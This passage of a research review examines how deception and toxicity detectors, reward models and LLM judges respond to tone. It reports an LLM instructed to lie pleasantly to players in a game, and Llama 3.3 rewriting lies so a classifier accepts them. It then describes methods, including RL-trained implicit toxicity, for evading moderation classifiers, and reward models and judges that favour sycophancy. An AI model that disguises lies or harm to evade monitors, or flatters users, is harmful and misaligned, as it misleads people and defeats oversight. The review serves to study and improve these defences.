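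That average covers very different tasks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a few labelled examples and had it classify three kinds of text as truthful or deceptive. It correctly classified 79.6% of courtroom statements, 74.5% of hotel reviews and only 55.7% of descriptions of people whom the speaker liked or disliked. In those descriptions, speakers could lie by praising someone they disliked or criticising someone they liked, so a pleasant tone was a poor guide to whether they meant it. A smaller model trained on similar descriptions reached 67.9%, which suggests that the wording held other clues.

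### Rewriting a lie to pass as the truth

Most of the liars in these studies were lying to a person and didn't know about any classifier. Pfründer and colleagues gave people and a language model a chance to adapt to one. They first trained a classifier on true and deceptive accounts of everyday events, such as breakfast with a niece. Its accuracy was 78% and its AUC was 0.86. They then recruited 330 people online and asked each to rewrite one statement so that the classifier would change its verdict. Some had to make a lie pass as true, and others had to make a true statement pass as a lie. Each person had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one. Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, did the same task 330 times.

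The rewritten text had to keep its meaning, read naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and runs in which Llama's text was too short. Another 349 people rated whether each version fitted a summary of the original story, and the researchers dropped the 70 human rewrites with the lowest ratings. This left 223 human attempts and 278 by Llama. The table shows how often people and Llama succeeded and how they changed the text. The Reality Monitoring score rises with words about perception and falls with words about thinking.

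| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that passed as lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Change in Reality Monitoring score, lie to truth | +0.81 | +2.26 |
| Change in Reality Monitoring score, truth to lie | −2.96 | +2.57 |
| Change in words about thinking, lie to truth | −0.91 | −1.36 |
| Change in words about thinking, truth to lie | +1.93 | −2.32 |

People changed the text in opposite directions depending on their goal, as Reality Monitoring predicts. They seem to know roughly what a lie reads like, even though people often name the wrong cues when asked. Llama changed more of the text but made much the same changes whatever its instructions. Those changes happened to make statements look true, so it was very good at disguising lies and nearly useless at making true statements look false. When disguising lies, it needed an average of 2.4 attempts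 to reach its best result, compared with 4.2 for people.

The 90.6% matters most because an adversary only has to make lies pass as true. A moderator who kept the old threshold would have missed about nine in ten of the lies Llama rewrote. Llama's rewrites still seem less damaging than the human ones when measured by AUC, which was 0.77 after Llama's and 0.59 after the human rewrites. Llama moved most lies just far enough to pass, but the truths it rewrote kept even higher scores, so the classifier could still rank many pairs correctly. Comparing either AUC with the original 0.86 also understates the drop, because the researchers used only statements that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence. On those statements, its AUC had started at 1.

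Selecting such confident verdicts makes some decline likely under any rewriting. As a check, Pfründer and colleagues had Llama paraphrase the same statements once, without mentioning lies or truth to it. The classifier then labelled 35.4% of the lies as true, compared with 53.8% after Llama's first attempt to fool it. Deliberate disguise accounts for the difference. The 35.4% is also worrying, because someone who uses a chatbot only to tidy up a false statement may disguise it by accident.

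One example from the experiment is suggestive, although the experiment wasn't designed to test tone. The original story about the niece is full of delight, and the classifier judged it deceptive with 84% confidence. A participant toned it down, changing "who I adore" to "really fond of" and the "gorgeous" day to a "really nice" one, and the classifier then judged it truthful with 78% confidence. Llama's version added a "perfect day" and "lasting memories", and the classifier still judged it marginally deceptive. Many other words changed too, so this case can't show that the warmth made the difference. The experiment used only one classifier, and some of the successful changes may have exploited its particular weaknesses.

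### People questioning an AI that may lie

People do no better when the liar is a polite AI. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a player questions two AI agents about a fictional crime and shuts down the one that seems guilty. One agent must tell the truth. The other may lie, but can also tell the truth when that is useful. Both run on GPT-4.1, and each answers up to four questions. Visitors to an Italian science festival completed 415 games over three days and chose the deceptive agent in 235 of them (56.6%).

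Tone was little help to the players, because the instructions required the deceptive agent to sound pleasant. In one scenario it had to "always appear cooperative and helpful". In another, a villain impersonating a superhero had to sound calm and friendly, while the real superhero had to sound calm and kind. Players were right in 46.7% of the superhero games, though the differences between scenarios could have been due to chance. Their questioning strategies didn't help much either. Those who directly accused an agent of lying were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the others, perhaps because an accusation gave the liar a chance to deny it convincingly.

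The deceptive agent's wording did differ from the honest agent's. It asked the player a question in return three times as often (0.36 question marks per answer against 0.12). It used hedges such as "perhaps" and "probably" in 29.8% of answers, compared with 16.6% for the honest agent. Its answers were also slightly shorter, at 71 words against 75. Candussio and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the two agents' differences in hedging, questions, length and the use of "...". The model identified the deceptive agent in 75.6% of the games left out of the fitting. Choosing the agent that used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time, which was also better than the players did.

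The comparison is somewhat unfair to the players, who had no labelled games to learn from. Unlike most real detectors, the statistical model could also use the fact that exactly one of the two agents was lying, and compare their answers to similar questions. Some of the deceptive agent's evasiveness came from its instructions to divert certain questions without answering directly.

The agent had a motive to seem innocent and managed its tone accordingly, but it had no reason to hide these markers because nobody had told it that anyone would count its hedges and questions. The 75.6% therefore measures how well the markers work before a deceiver learns about them. In the rewriting experiment, by contrast, Llama 3.3 saw the classifier's verdict after every attempt. Candussio and colleagues did not run a version of their game in which the deceptive agent received similar feedback.

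## How do attackers get past toxicity classifiers by changing tone?

Someone who posts abuse on a platform with an automatic filter can often see whether the message appears and try again if it doesn't, which is the kind of feedback Llama 3.3 had in the rewriting experiment. Researchers playing this role have got past toxicity classifiers by adding pleasant words to a hostile message, disguising or replacing the offensive words, and rewriting the message so that it keeps its harmful meaning but no longer sounds hostile. Retraining largely fixes the weakness to added words, but rewriting still got past commercial moderation services and large language models in 2026.

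Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and tested classifiers that are now out of date, so their success rates don't apply to current classifiers. The experiments still show why the attacks work.

### Why classifiers learn words and tone

A toxicity classifier trained on labelled comments learns to rely on the features that best separate toxic comments from the rest. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google and Jigsaw took millions of comments from publishers and had panels of ten people rate them from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Most people who write abusive comments don't try to hide the abuse, so swear words and insults distinguish toxic comments well.

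Hateful posts are rare, so researchers often search for them by keyword, which strengthens this tendency. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 30% of the posts in one set of 24,802 tweets, and 26% in another set of 80,000, were free of swear words and slurs. A classifier can do well on such data while learning little about politely expressed harm.

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from earlier papers to see what they had learned. On Wikipedia comments, a simple statistical model that counted short strings of letters reached an F1 score of 0.86, and a neural network reached 0.87. The researchers concluded that even the complicated models relied on little more than associations between labels and words or word fragments. These associations were also specific to the training data, and the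 simple model's score fell to between 0.24 and 0.50 on three sets of tweets.

Perspective's scores also depended on individual words. "You are great" had a toxicity score of 0.03, which rose to 0.82 when Gröndahl and colleagues inserted a swear word. When Hosseini and colleagues negated the insults in nine abusive sentences, for example by changing "stupid" to "not stupid", the scores stayed between 0.65 and 0.84.

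An attacker can lower a message's toxicity score by adding pleasant words to an insult. Suppose a simplified classifier gives each word a weight, adds the weights to get a total t, and reports a toxicity score of 1/(1 + e^(−t)). An insult with a weight of 3 scores 0.95 on its own. If each pleasant word has a weight of −0.4, adding nine of them lowers the total to −0.6 and the score to 0.35, although the insult is still there.

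Gröndahl and colleagues point out that adding hateful words to an ordinary message makes it hateful, but a hateful message stays hateful when ordinary words are added. A classifier that adds up the evidence for and against hatefulness treats the two cases alike, unlike a human reader.

### Adding pleasant words

Gröndahl and colleagues added between 10 and 50 random words to the end of each hateful message. These were either common English words or words that occurred often in the non-hateful part of the detector's training data. Six of the seven detectors did worse. One neural network's F1 score for hateful messages fell from 0.70 to 0.27 with common words and to 0.15 with words from the non-hateful data. The seventh detector's performance barely changed, probably because most of its non-hateful training examples were offensive tweets, so innocuous words did not make a message look like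 one of them.

Adding common words hurt the two detectors that process letters instead of whole words almost as much as adding non-hateful words did (the scores differed by only 0.01 or 0.02). For these detectors, diluting the hostile words seems to have mattered more than adding friendly ones.

The "love" in the paper's title refers to an attack that removed the spaces between words and added only the word "love". Removing the spaces caused most of the drop in detection. On its own, it cut the F1 scores of the word-based detectors to 0.01 or less, and those of the letter-based ones from 0.75 to about 0.55. Adding "love" lowered the letter-based scores by at most another 0.02. The combined attack reduced Perspective's scores for nine abusive sentences from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37, but this is weak evidence of the effect of one pleasant word, because the spaces were removed too.

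In *No offence, Bert*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) tested pleasant words more directly. They took short set phrases such as "I hate you", added words that a sentiment dictionary rates as strongly positive, and scored the results with 14 openly available English models. Nine words were enough to bring almost every model's toxicity score below 0.5, the usual cut-off. One model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.30. Another model needed 23 words, and one still gave a high score after 252.

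The attack also worked on models for seven other languages. Adding one word lowered a Vietnamese classifier's toxicity score from 0.996 to 0.008. In English, the attack worked about as well when the added words were labelled as text for a bot, so an attacker could evade the classifier without confusing the human reader.

The commercial tools were more robust. After 16 added words, Perspective's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. The score from one version of OpenAI's moderation tool fell from 0.64 to 0.27, and the score from a newer version fell from 0.95 to 0.72.

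Tests on short phrases probably exaggerate the danger, because a few added words can outnumber the original ones. When Berezin and colleagues attacked a classifier on Jigsaw's dataset of real comments, adding 50 positive words lowered its F1 score only from 0.80 to 0.79, but adding 15 positive sentences lowered it to 0.44. Sentences are also harder to filter out than a list of unconnected words, because they are grammatical.

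Developers can respond with adversarial training, adding successful attacks to the training data with the correct labels. Gröndahl and colleagues retrained the neural network whose score had fallen from 0.70 to 0.27, and it recovered to 0.68. Berezin and colleagues' classifier regained its original score after the same treatment.

Training a classifier on one form of the attack protected only partly against the other. A classifier trained on messages with added words detected 68% of the toxic messages with added sentences. One trained on messages with added sentences detected 93% of the toxic messages with added words, but only 57% of the messages it flagged were toxic.

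### Disguising or replacing the offensive words

Hosseini and colleagues misspelled the insults in a message or broke them up with punctuation, leaving the rest unchanged. This lowered the scores of nine sentences from the demonstration page of Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, from between 0.79 and 0.91 to between 0.02 and 0.20. A human reader still sees the insult, so this attack hides a hostile tone from the classifier instead of changing it. A spell-checker can undo many of the changes. Google seems to have improved Perspective by the following year, when Gröndahl and colleagues found that the same misspelled sentences scored between 0.38 and 0.94.

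An attacker who replaces an offensive word with a different word leaves no misspelling to correct. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, looked for replacements in 8.5 million deleted tweets that existing classifiers had not marked as offensive. They reasoned that users or moderators had probably flagged many of these tweets, so the tweets should contain expressions that people find offensive but classifiers miss. They used one classifier's scores to choose replacements, then tested the altered tweets on other classifiers.

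Before the attack, the classifiers recognised between 54% and 69% of the offensive tweets. Replacing words lowered these rates by 11 to 46 percentage points, depending on the classifier and the version of the attack. Perspective's rate, originally 68%, fell by 15 to 34 points. Rusert and colleagues report that the altered tweets could remain readable and keep their meaning.

Their design also weakens Hosseini and colleagues' proposal to suspend users after several failed attempts, because an attacker who practises on a different classifier doesn't need many attempts on the real one.

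The main difficulty with replacing words is that a milder word often makes the message milder, and the classifier is then right to let it pass. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) quote an automatic replacement that turned the "incompetent idiots" running Seattle into "capable geeks". They ran 25 versions of published attacks and collected 936,742 altered texts, then removed duplicates and texts that were ungrammatical, unnatural or no longer toxic, which left 264,672 (28%). About half of the original collection was duplicates, but human raters also judged about 11% of a sample from it to be non-toxic. Counting every "safe" verdict as a successful attack therefore overstates how often attacks succeed.

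Zhu and colleagues tested four moderation tools on the texts that remained. For texts derived from Wikipedia comments, NeMo Guardrails (running on GPT-3.5) missed 9%, OpenAI's moderation tool 22%, Detoxify 36% and Llama Guard 77%. But on harmless texts that the researchers had altered to look toxic, NeMo Guardrails raised a false alarm 60% of the time and Llama Guard only 3%. NeMo Guardrails' low miss rate may therefore come partly from flagging more text in general, not just from being better at detecting disguised abuse.

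### Removing the hostile surface

An attacker can also rewrite the whole message, keeping its harmful meaning while removing both the offensive words and the hostile tone. Researchers call the result implicit toxicity. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke et al., 2023) quotes a reply about factory work in the Industrial Revolution, in which GPT-3.5 wrote that children "were able to learn valuable skills and contribute to the economy". Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 0.03. The reply sounds cheerful and contains no abuse, and a reader needs to know something about child labour to see what is wrong with it.

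Hartvigsen and colleagues had already produced such text with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They generated 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half intended to be toxic and half harmless. About 98% contained no swear words or slurs. On a sample of 792 statements that people had checked, two widely used classifiers each had an AUC of 0.57, barely better than guessing.

The researchers also tried steering GPT-3 against HateBERT, one of those classifiers. Their program weighed how natural each possible next word was against how HateBERT would classify the resulting text. For toxic prompts, it favoured text that HateBERT would classify as harmless, and for harmless prompts, text that HateBERT would classify as toxic. On 125 prompts, HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of the steered statements and 16.8% of the unsteered ones.

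But steering the statements to look harmless also made their content less harmful. On a scale from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very offensive), people rated the statements from toxic prompts 2.97 on average with steering and 3.75 without it.

Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding harm as well as disguise. They trained LLaMA-13B, an openly available language model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training favours those with the highest scores. A reward model gave higher scores to implicitly toxic answers than to openly toxic or harmless ones, and a penalty was subtracted if an existing toxicity classifier caught the answer.

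When the researchers kept the penalty but dropped the reward model, human labellers judged only 20.9% of the answers toxic, compared with 58.8% for the full method. A model under pressure only to satisfy a classifier mostly wrote harmless text. The pressure produced disguised harm when the model was also rewarded for harmful answers, and a strategic adversary has a similar incentive to cause harm.

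The table shows the percentage of toxic texts that each of five classifiers missed. The first column of results is for offensive tweets that other researchers had found by keyword. The other two are for texts that LLaMA-13B wrote after learning from GPT-3.5's examples of implicit toxicity, one before reinforcement learning and one after it.

| Classifier | Openly offensive tweets | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
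|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 14.1% | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 73.2% | 94.6% | 97.8% |
| Classifier trained on ToxiGen | 14.4% | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Classifier trained on provoked chatbot conversations | 1.9% | 64.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-3.5-era language model as judge | 6.2% | 58.3% | 62.9% |

The model gained most of its ability to evade classifiers before reinforcement learning, by copying how GPT-3.5 wrote when prompted for implicit toxicity. Reinforcement learning helped most against the classifier trained on chatbot conversations, whose verdicts were used to penalize the model. The gains against the other four classifiers were smaller, but they show that training against one classifier can help a model evade others.

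The figures for LLaMA count only answers that the human labellers considered toxic. After reinforcement learning, they considered 58.8% of the answers toxic, so about 59% of all answers were toxic and passed Perspective, and about 37% were toxic and passed the language model judge.

### Detectors in 2026

In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested much newer detectors on Chinese text. For their method, the Chinese Implicit Toxicity Attack, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write toxic replies to discussion topics, then used reinforcement learning to make the replies more indirect. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reward depended both on fooling a detector and on keeping the harmful meaning. Finally, other small models disguised the wording, for example with similar-sounding characters or emoji.

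The reward did not use any of the seven detectors in the final test. Two were commercial moderation services, from Tencent and Baidu. Three were then-recent large language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which all had successors by the end of the year. The others were DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, two open Chinese models from 2025. The table shows the percentage of toxic texts that each detector missed. The figures for ordinary posts are averages over five public datasets.

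| Detector | Ordinary toxic posts | Indirect replies | Indirect replies with disguised wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 80.5% | 90.3% | 91.8% |
| Baidu | 82.7% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.6% | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.8% | 67.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.4% | 41.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.6% | 44.8% | 46.7% |
| Average | 54.4% | 68.4% | 69.5% |

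The full attack had an average success rate of 69.48%. But the detectors had already missed more than half of the ordinary toxic posts, so the attack added about 15 percentage points. Some of the original misses may be disagreements about what counts as toxic. Nearly all of the increase came from the indirect replies, and the disguised wording added only about one point.

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B had the lowest miss rates, but they may not be the best detectors, because the miss rate covers only toxic texts and a detector that flagged everything would score perfectly. All seven detectors also received each reply without the topic it answered, which may have made some replies hard to recognise as toxic.

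Kang and colleagues also checked that the texts were still harmful. A text counted towards the success rate only if an independent judge classified it as toxic, and the researchers verified the samples by hand. Of 1,361 discussion topics, 725 led to a toxic reply before reinforcement learning and 1,055 afterwards. Three people with backgrounds in Chinese linguistics then rated examples on five-point scales, and the final texts averaged 3.97 for harmfulness.

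Reinforcement learning raised the replies' indirectness rating from 3.47 to 4.00 and their naturalness rating from 3.95 to 4.20. Unlike the steered statements in ToxiGen, the replies became harder to detect without becoming less harmful. Disguising the wording then reduced naturalness considerably, to 3.59, for only a small gain in evasion.

The attack worked better for some aims than for others. Reinforcement learning raised GPT-5.4's miss rate from 60% to 83% when the original post was sarcastic, but only from 44% to 51% when it directly attacked someone. This fits the exception for attackers who aim to be openly hostile.

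### People who try to beat a classifier

Human attackers, like language models, learn to avoid hostile words. In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, showed crowdworkers a classifier's verdicts and asked them to write messages that it would mark as safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a new online acquaintance. Each worker could earn up to five points for fooling the classifier, with two attempts per point. Other workers wrote offensive messages without having to fool a classifier.

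The workers quickly began using less profanity. It appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary offensive messages, but in only 2.6% of those written against the classifier in the first round and 1.2% by the third, after the researchers had retrained it twice. The likelihood ratio of profanity as a cue therefore fell by a factor of about 15.

To see what had replaced the profanity, the researchers had people label 100 first-round messages and 100 ordinary ones without knowing which was which. The first-round messages used figurative language more often (19% compared with 11%), as well as negation (23% compared with 12%), and more of them required knowledge of the world (14% compared with 8%). A classifier can't recognise such messages by matching them against a list of bad words.

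A detector can also fail because the people it monitors write in a different style for reasons unrelated to evasion. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages people had sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot. About 7% were toxic. Perspective, at its recommended cut-off of 0.7, caught 2.7% of the toxic messages, and OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7%.

These users were giving a chatbot questions and instructions, and an instruction to write something abusive can sound as neutral as any other. Most of them were probably not trying to fool a classifier. But 1.75% of all messages were attempts to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules, which is known as jailbreaking. Perspective caught 1.2% of those attempts.

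The classifier's scores were still somewhat useful. Lin and colleagues used a very low cut-off to set aside messages that were almost certainly harmless, which reduced their labelling work by about 60%. A trial suggested that this would miss only one toxic message in 48. The usual cut-off was therefore a large part of the problem.

Training on chatbot messages also helped. A small language model trained on other toxicity datasets found 37% of the toxic messages, while the same model trained on chatbot messages found 69%. For jailbreaking attempts, the detection rate rose from 5% to 84%.

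### Does retraining work against new attacks?

Adversarial training can restore much of the detection lost to an attack, at least when the test texts resemble the training texts. Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier called DistilBERT on their collection of altered texts, and its miss rate on other altered texts fell from 75% to 15%. Detoxify's miss rate fell from 54% to 23% with the same kind of training. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed, but false alarms on altered harmless text increased unless the researchers balanced the training data.

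The classifiers had probably been trained on the same attack methods used in the test, because the researchers describe setting aside individual texts, not whole types of attack. The paper nevertheless describes the result as robustness to unseen attacks. DistilBERT's starting figure is also unusually high because the researchers had created many of the altered texts by attacking classifiers of the same kind.

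Wen and colleagues' results are more informative about new attacks. They trained a classifier on an older dataset plus 4,000 toxic answers, half from GPT-3.5 and half from their own reinforcement-learning model. It recognised 78.7% of the reinforcement-learning model's toxic answers. A version trained without that model's answers still recognised 71.6%, compared with 9.8% for a similar classifier trained only on the older dataset. Most of the protection therefore carried over to a model the classifier had not been trained on. However, the two sources were closely related, because the reinforcement-learning model had first learned from GPT-3.5's answers.

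ToxiGen also tested a classifier on text that differed more from its training data. It trained HateBERT on statements written by GPT-3, which raised the classifier's AUC on other statements from the same collection from 0.57 to 0.96. On three sets of human-written text, the AUC rose less, from 0.47–0.60 to 0.66–0.71. The classifier had learned something general about implicit toxicity, but much of its 0.96 AUC may reflect the style of GPT-3's statements.

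Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a defensive detector, using toxic replies produced by their attack. The detector classified 91.97% of texts correctly on five public Chinese test sets, compared with 90.83% for the same model trained on an equal number of examples from a mixture of public data. The attack's output was therefore useful training material, but a gain of about one point on public posts doesn't show how well the detector protects against the attack itself. The detector also did worse than the model trained on public data on a test set that focuses on disguised wording, scoring 94.5% compared with 98.5%.

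A determined attacker would study the retrained classifier for new weaknesses. Dinan and colleagues came closest to testing this, because their workers faced an improved classifier in each round. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Retraining made the classifier much harder to fool, but workers who could see its outputs still succeeded about a third of the time in the third round.

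The improvement depended on learning from attacks. A classifier trained instead on 3,000 ordinary offensive messages reached an F1 score of only 14% on messages from the third round, compared with 60% for one trained on all three rounds of attacks. One trained on only the first round of attacks reached 32%, so training on earlier attacks helped with later ones, but far from completely. Training on attacks also made the classifier worse at judging the original Wikipedia comments, where its F1 score fell from 83% to 78% over the three rounds.

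Dinan and colleagues then showed the workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it offensively, while the classifier received only their reply. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" sounds encouraging, but it is harmful as a reply to someone who has asked whether to hurt themselves, and no classifier can recognise that harm from the reply alone. The average score rose again, to 2.89. After the researchers trained classifiers on these conversations, the best one reached an F1 score of 66% with the preceding messages and 59% without them.

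## Why do reward models and AI judges pay for pleasant tone?

A toxicity classifier that is too lenient towards polite wording lets some harmful messages through. The same fault in a reward model can do more damage, because developers use its scores to train other AI systems, which then produce more of whatever scored well. Reward models can learn to give pleasant wording higher scores because it accompanies good answers in their training data, even if none of the people who labelled the data cared about it. The measured effects vary. Several reward models and LLM judges give higher scores to positive or agreeable answers, but the LLM judges of 2026 penalise both cheerful and angry wording, and angry wording more.

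### How a reward model learns from pairs

To train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, developers need a formula that links those choices to the score, r, that the model gives each answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(answer 1 is preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

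Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the label doesn't record why the labeller preferred one answer.

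Suppose labellers care only about accuracy, but accurate writers also tend to be warm. The reward model can recognise warmth but can't check the facts. In 100 pairs where only one answer is warm, labellers prefer the warm answer 60 times because it is more often the accurate one. If the reward model gives warm answers a bonus of w and can't otherwise tell the two answers apart, the loss is lowest when σ(w) = 0.6, so w = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. The model now rewards warmth, although the labellers cared only about accuracy. If it could recognise accuracy, it could predict their choices without the bonus.

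Training a second model on these scores can greatly enlarge the effect. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with the penalty weighted by a number β. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a warm answer by about 58, compared with a neutral answer that is otherwise just as good. A model that began by giving each half the time would end up giving the warm one 98% of the time. Real training rarely reaches the ideal solution, but it can still turn a 60–40 tendency in the data into a model that gives the warm answer nearly every time.

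Real datasets contain such tendencies. In 2,500 pairs from the data behind several leading reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer was formatted as a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Even that smaller preference would justify adding 0.18 to the score of an answer with jargon, in a reward model with no other information about the answers.

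### Rewriting answers in a more positive tone

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) looked for such bonuses in a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, before and after it was trained on a widely used Anthropic dataset. The dataset contains 160,800 pairs of dialogues that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each dialogue for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the reward when the others were held constant. After training, harmlessness added 2.09 points on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2, and positive sentiment was also among the five features that added most.

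This doesn't show that the tone itself raised the reward, because positive answers may be better in ways that the 19 features don't measure. So the researchers had Mistral 7B, a small language model, rewrite a random 1% of the pairs, changing the style but keeping the meaning. They analysed only the pairs whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness had stayed the same. The reward model matched the human choice on 74% of the original pairs and 71% of the rewritten ones.

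Of the five features they tracked through the rewriting, only sentiment was statistically significantly associated with new disagreements. The odds of a new disagreement were 1.13 times as high when the chosen answer became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected answer became more positive. (The paper's text attributes the second result to chosen answers too, but the coefficient is for rejected answers.) A reward model that gives a bonus for positive tone would tend to produce both results.

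The bonus seems small. If the chance of a new disagreement were 10%, multiplying the odds by 1.13 would raise it to only about 11%. Some of the disagreements may also reflect poor human labels, because GPT-4 Turbo often agreed with the reward model rather than with people. This reward model, with 435 million parameters, is also much smaller than the leading ones. Still, the bias arose even though OpenAssistant hadn't set out to reward cheerfulness and Mistral wasn't trying to raise the scores of bad answers.

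### Flattery, length and structure

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features separately, using counterfactual pairs, in which two texts have the same content but differ in one feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both texts in a pair were rewrites, so a general preference for rewritten text would not distort the comparison.

The five features were length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. To test sycophancy, the researchers wrote 100 questions that contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The sycophantic version of each answer validated the user's view and mirrored their language. Four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose between the versions, and three people voted on each pair.

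The LLM judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs. Choosing at random would produce 50% disagreement, so the reward models were only a little better than chance at predicting when people would prefer the sycophantic answer.

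Reward models overvalued length, preferring the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure about as much, and reward models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs.

With about 100 pairs per feature, each percentage could easily be off by up to ten points, which is too little to explain the gap of at least 25 points between LLM judges and people. But the sycophantic rewrites made answers both warmer and more supportive of the user's opinion, so it isn't clear which change the judges liked.

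### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested agreement separately from warmth. They took questions with known answers and kept only those where a reward model scored the correct option highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the model still scored the correct option highest. An ideal reward model would agree with the user whenever the user was right and never otherwise. The table shows how often each model agreed with the user.

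| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | more than 99% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

DeBERTa is an older model from OpenAssistant. The other four were at or near the top of a standard benchmark, yet in about a quarter of cases, even the best of them dropped its top-ranked answer when the user suggested a wrong one. The problem is therefore larger than the preference for positive wording in SEAL, but it concerns what an answer endorses rather than its tone.

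Reward models also gave higher scores to a confident tone. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. When the answers were wrong, all five models scored the direct version higher than the hedged one. Training on such scores would discourage a model from expressing doubt, even when it is wrong.

All five models also had a length bias. DeBERTa favoured long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, penalised long answers instead, and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

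### Warm words from the base model

Labelled pairs are one source of bias in a reward model. Another is the existing language model that developers usually build it from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer.

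Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. To test this more widely, the new study used a list of words psychologists had sorted into "communion" (relationships with others, such as "friends") and "agency" (individual achievement, such as "success"). Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher and agency words lower than Llama-based models did, with medium-sized differences (d = 0.40–0.43). When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as expected if the models favour these values and not just these words.

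Models from both families gave high scores to some communion words. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, they included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama models gave these words before any reward training. They also trained their own reward models from both families on identical data, and described the inherited difference as "surprisingly durable". A developer who chooses Gemma may therefore get a reward model that gives higher scores to words like "love" and "harmony", even though no labeller expressed that preference. Collecting cleaner labels would not necessarily remove this bias, which is another accidental one. But the tests used one-word answers, so they don't show how much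 the bias affects the scores of whole paragraphs.

### LLM judges and emotional tone

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that a judge might mistake polite or emotional wording for quality. The best recent measurements show that tone sways judges, but mostly in the opposite direction. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026 (including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash), two older ones, and eight "typed decision models", a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text.

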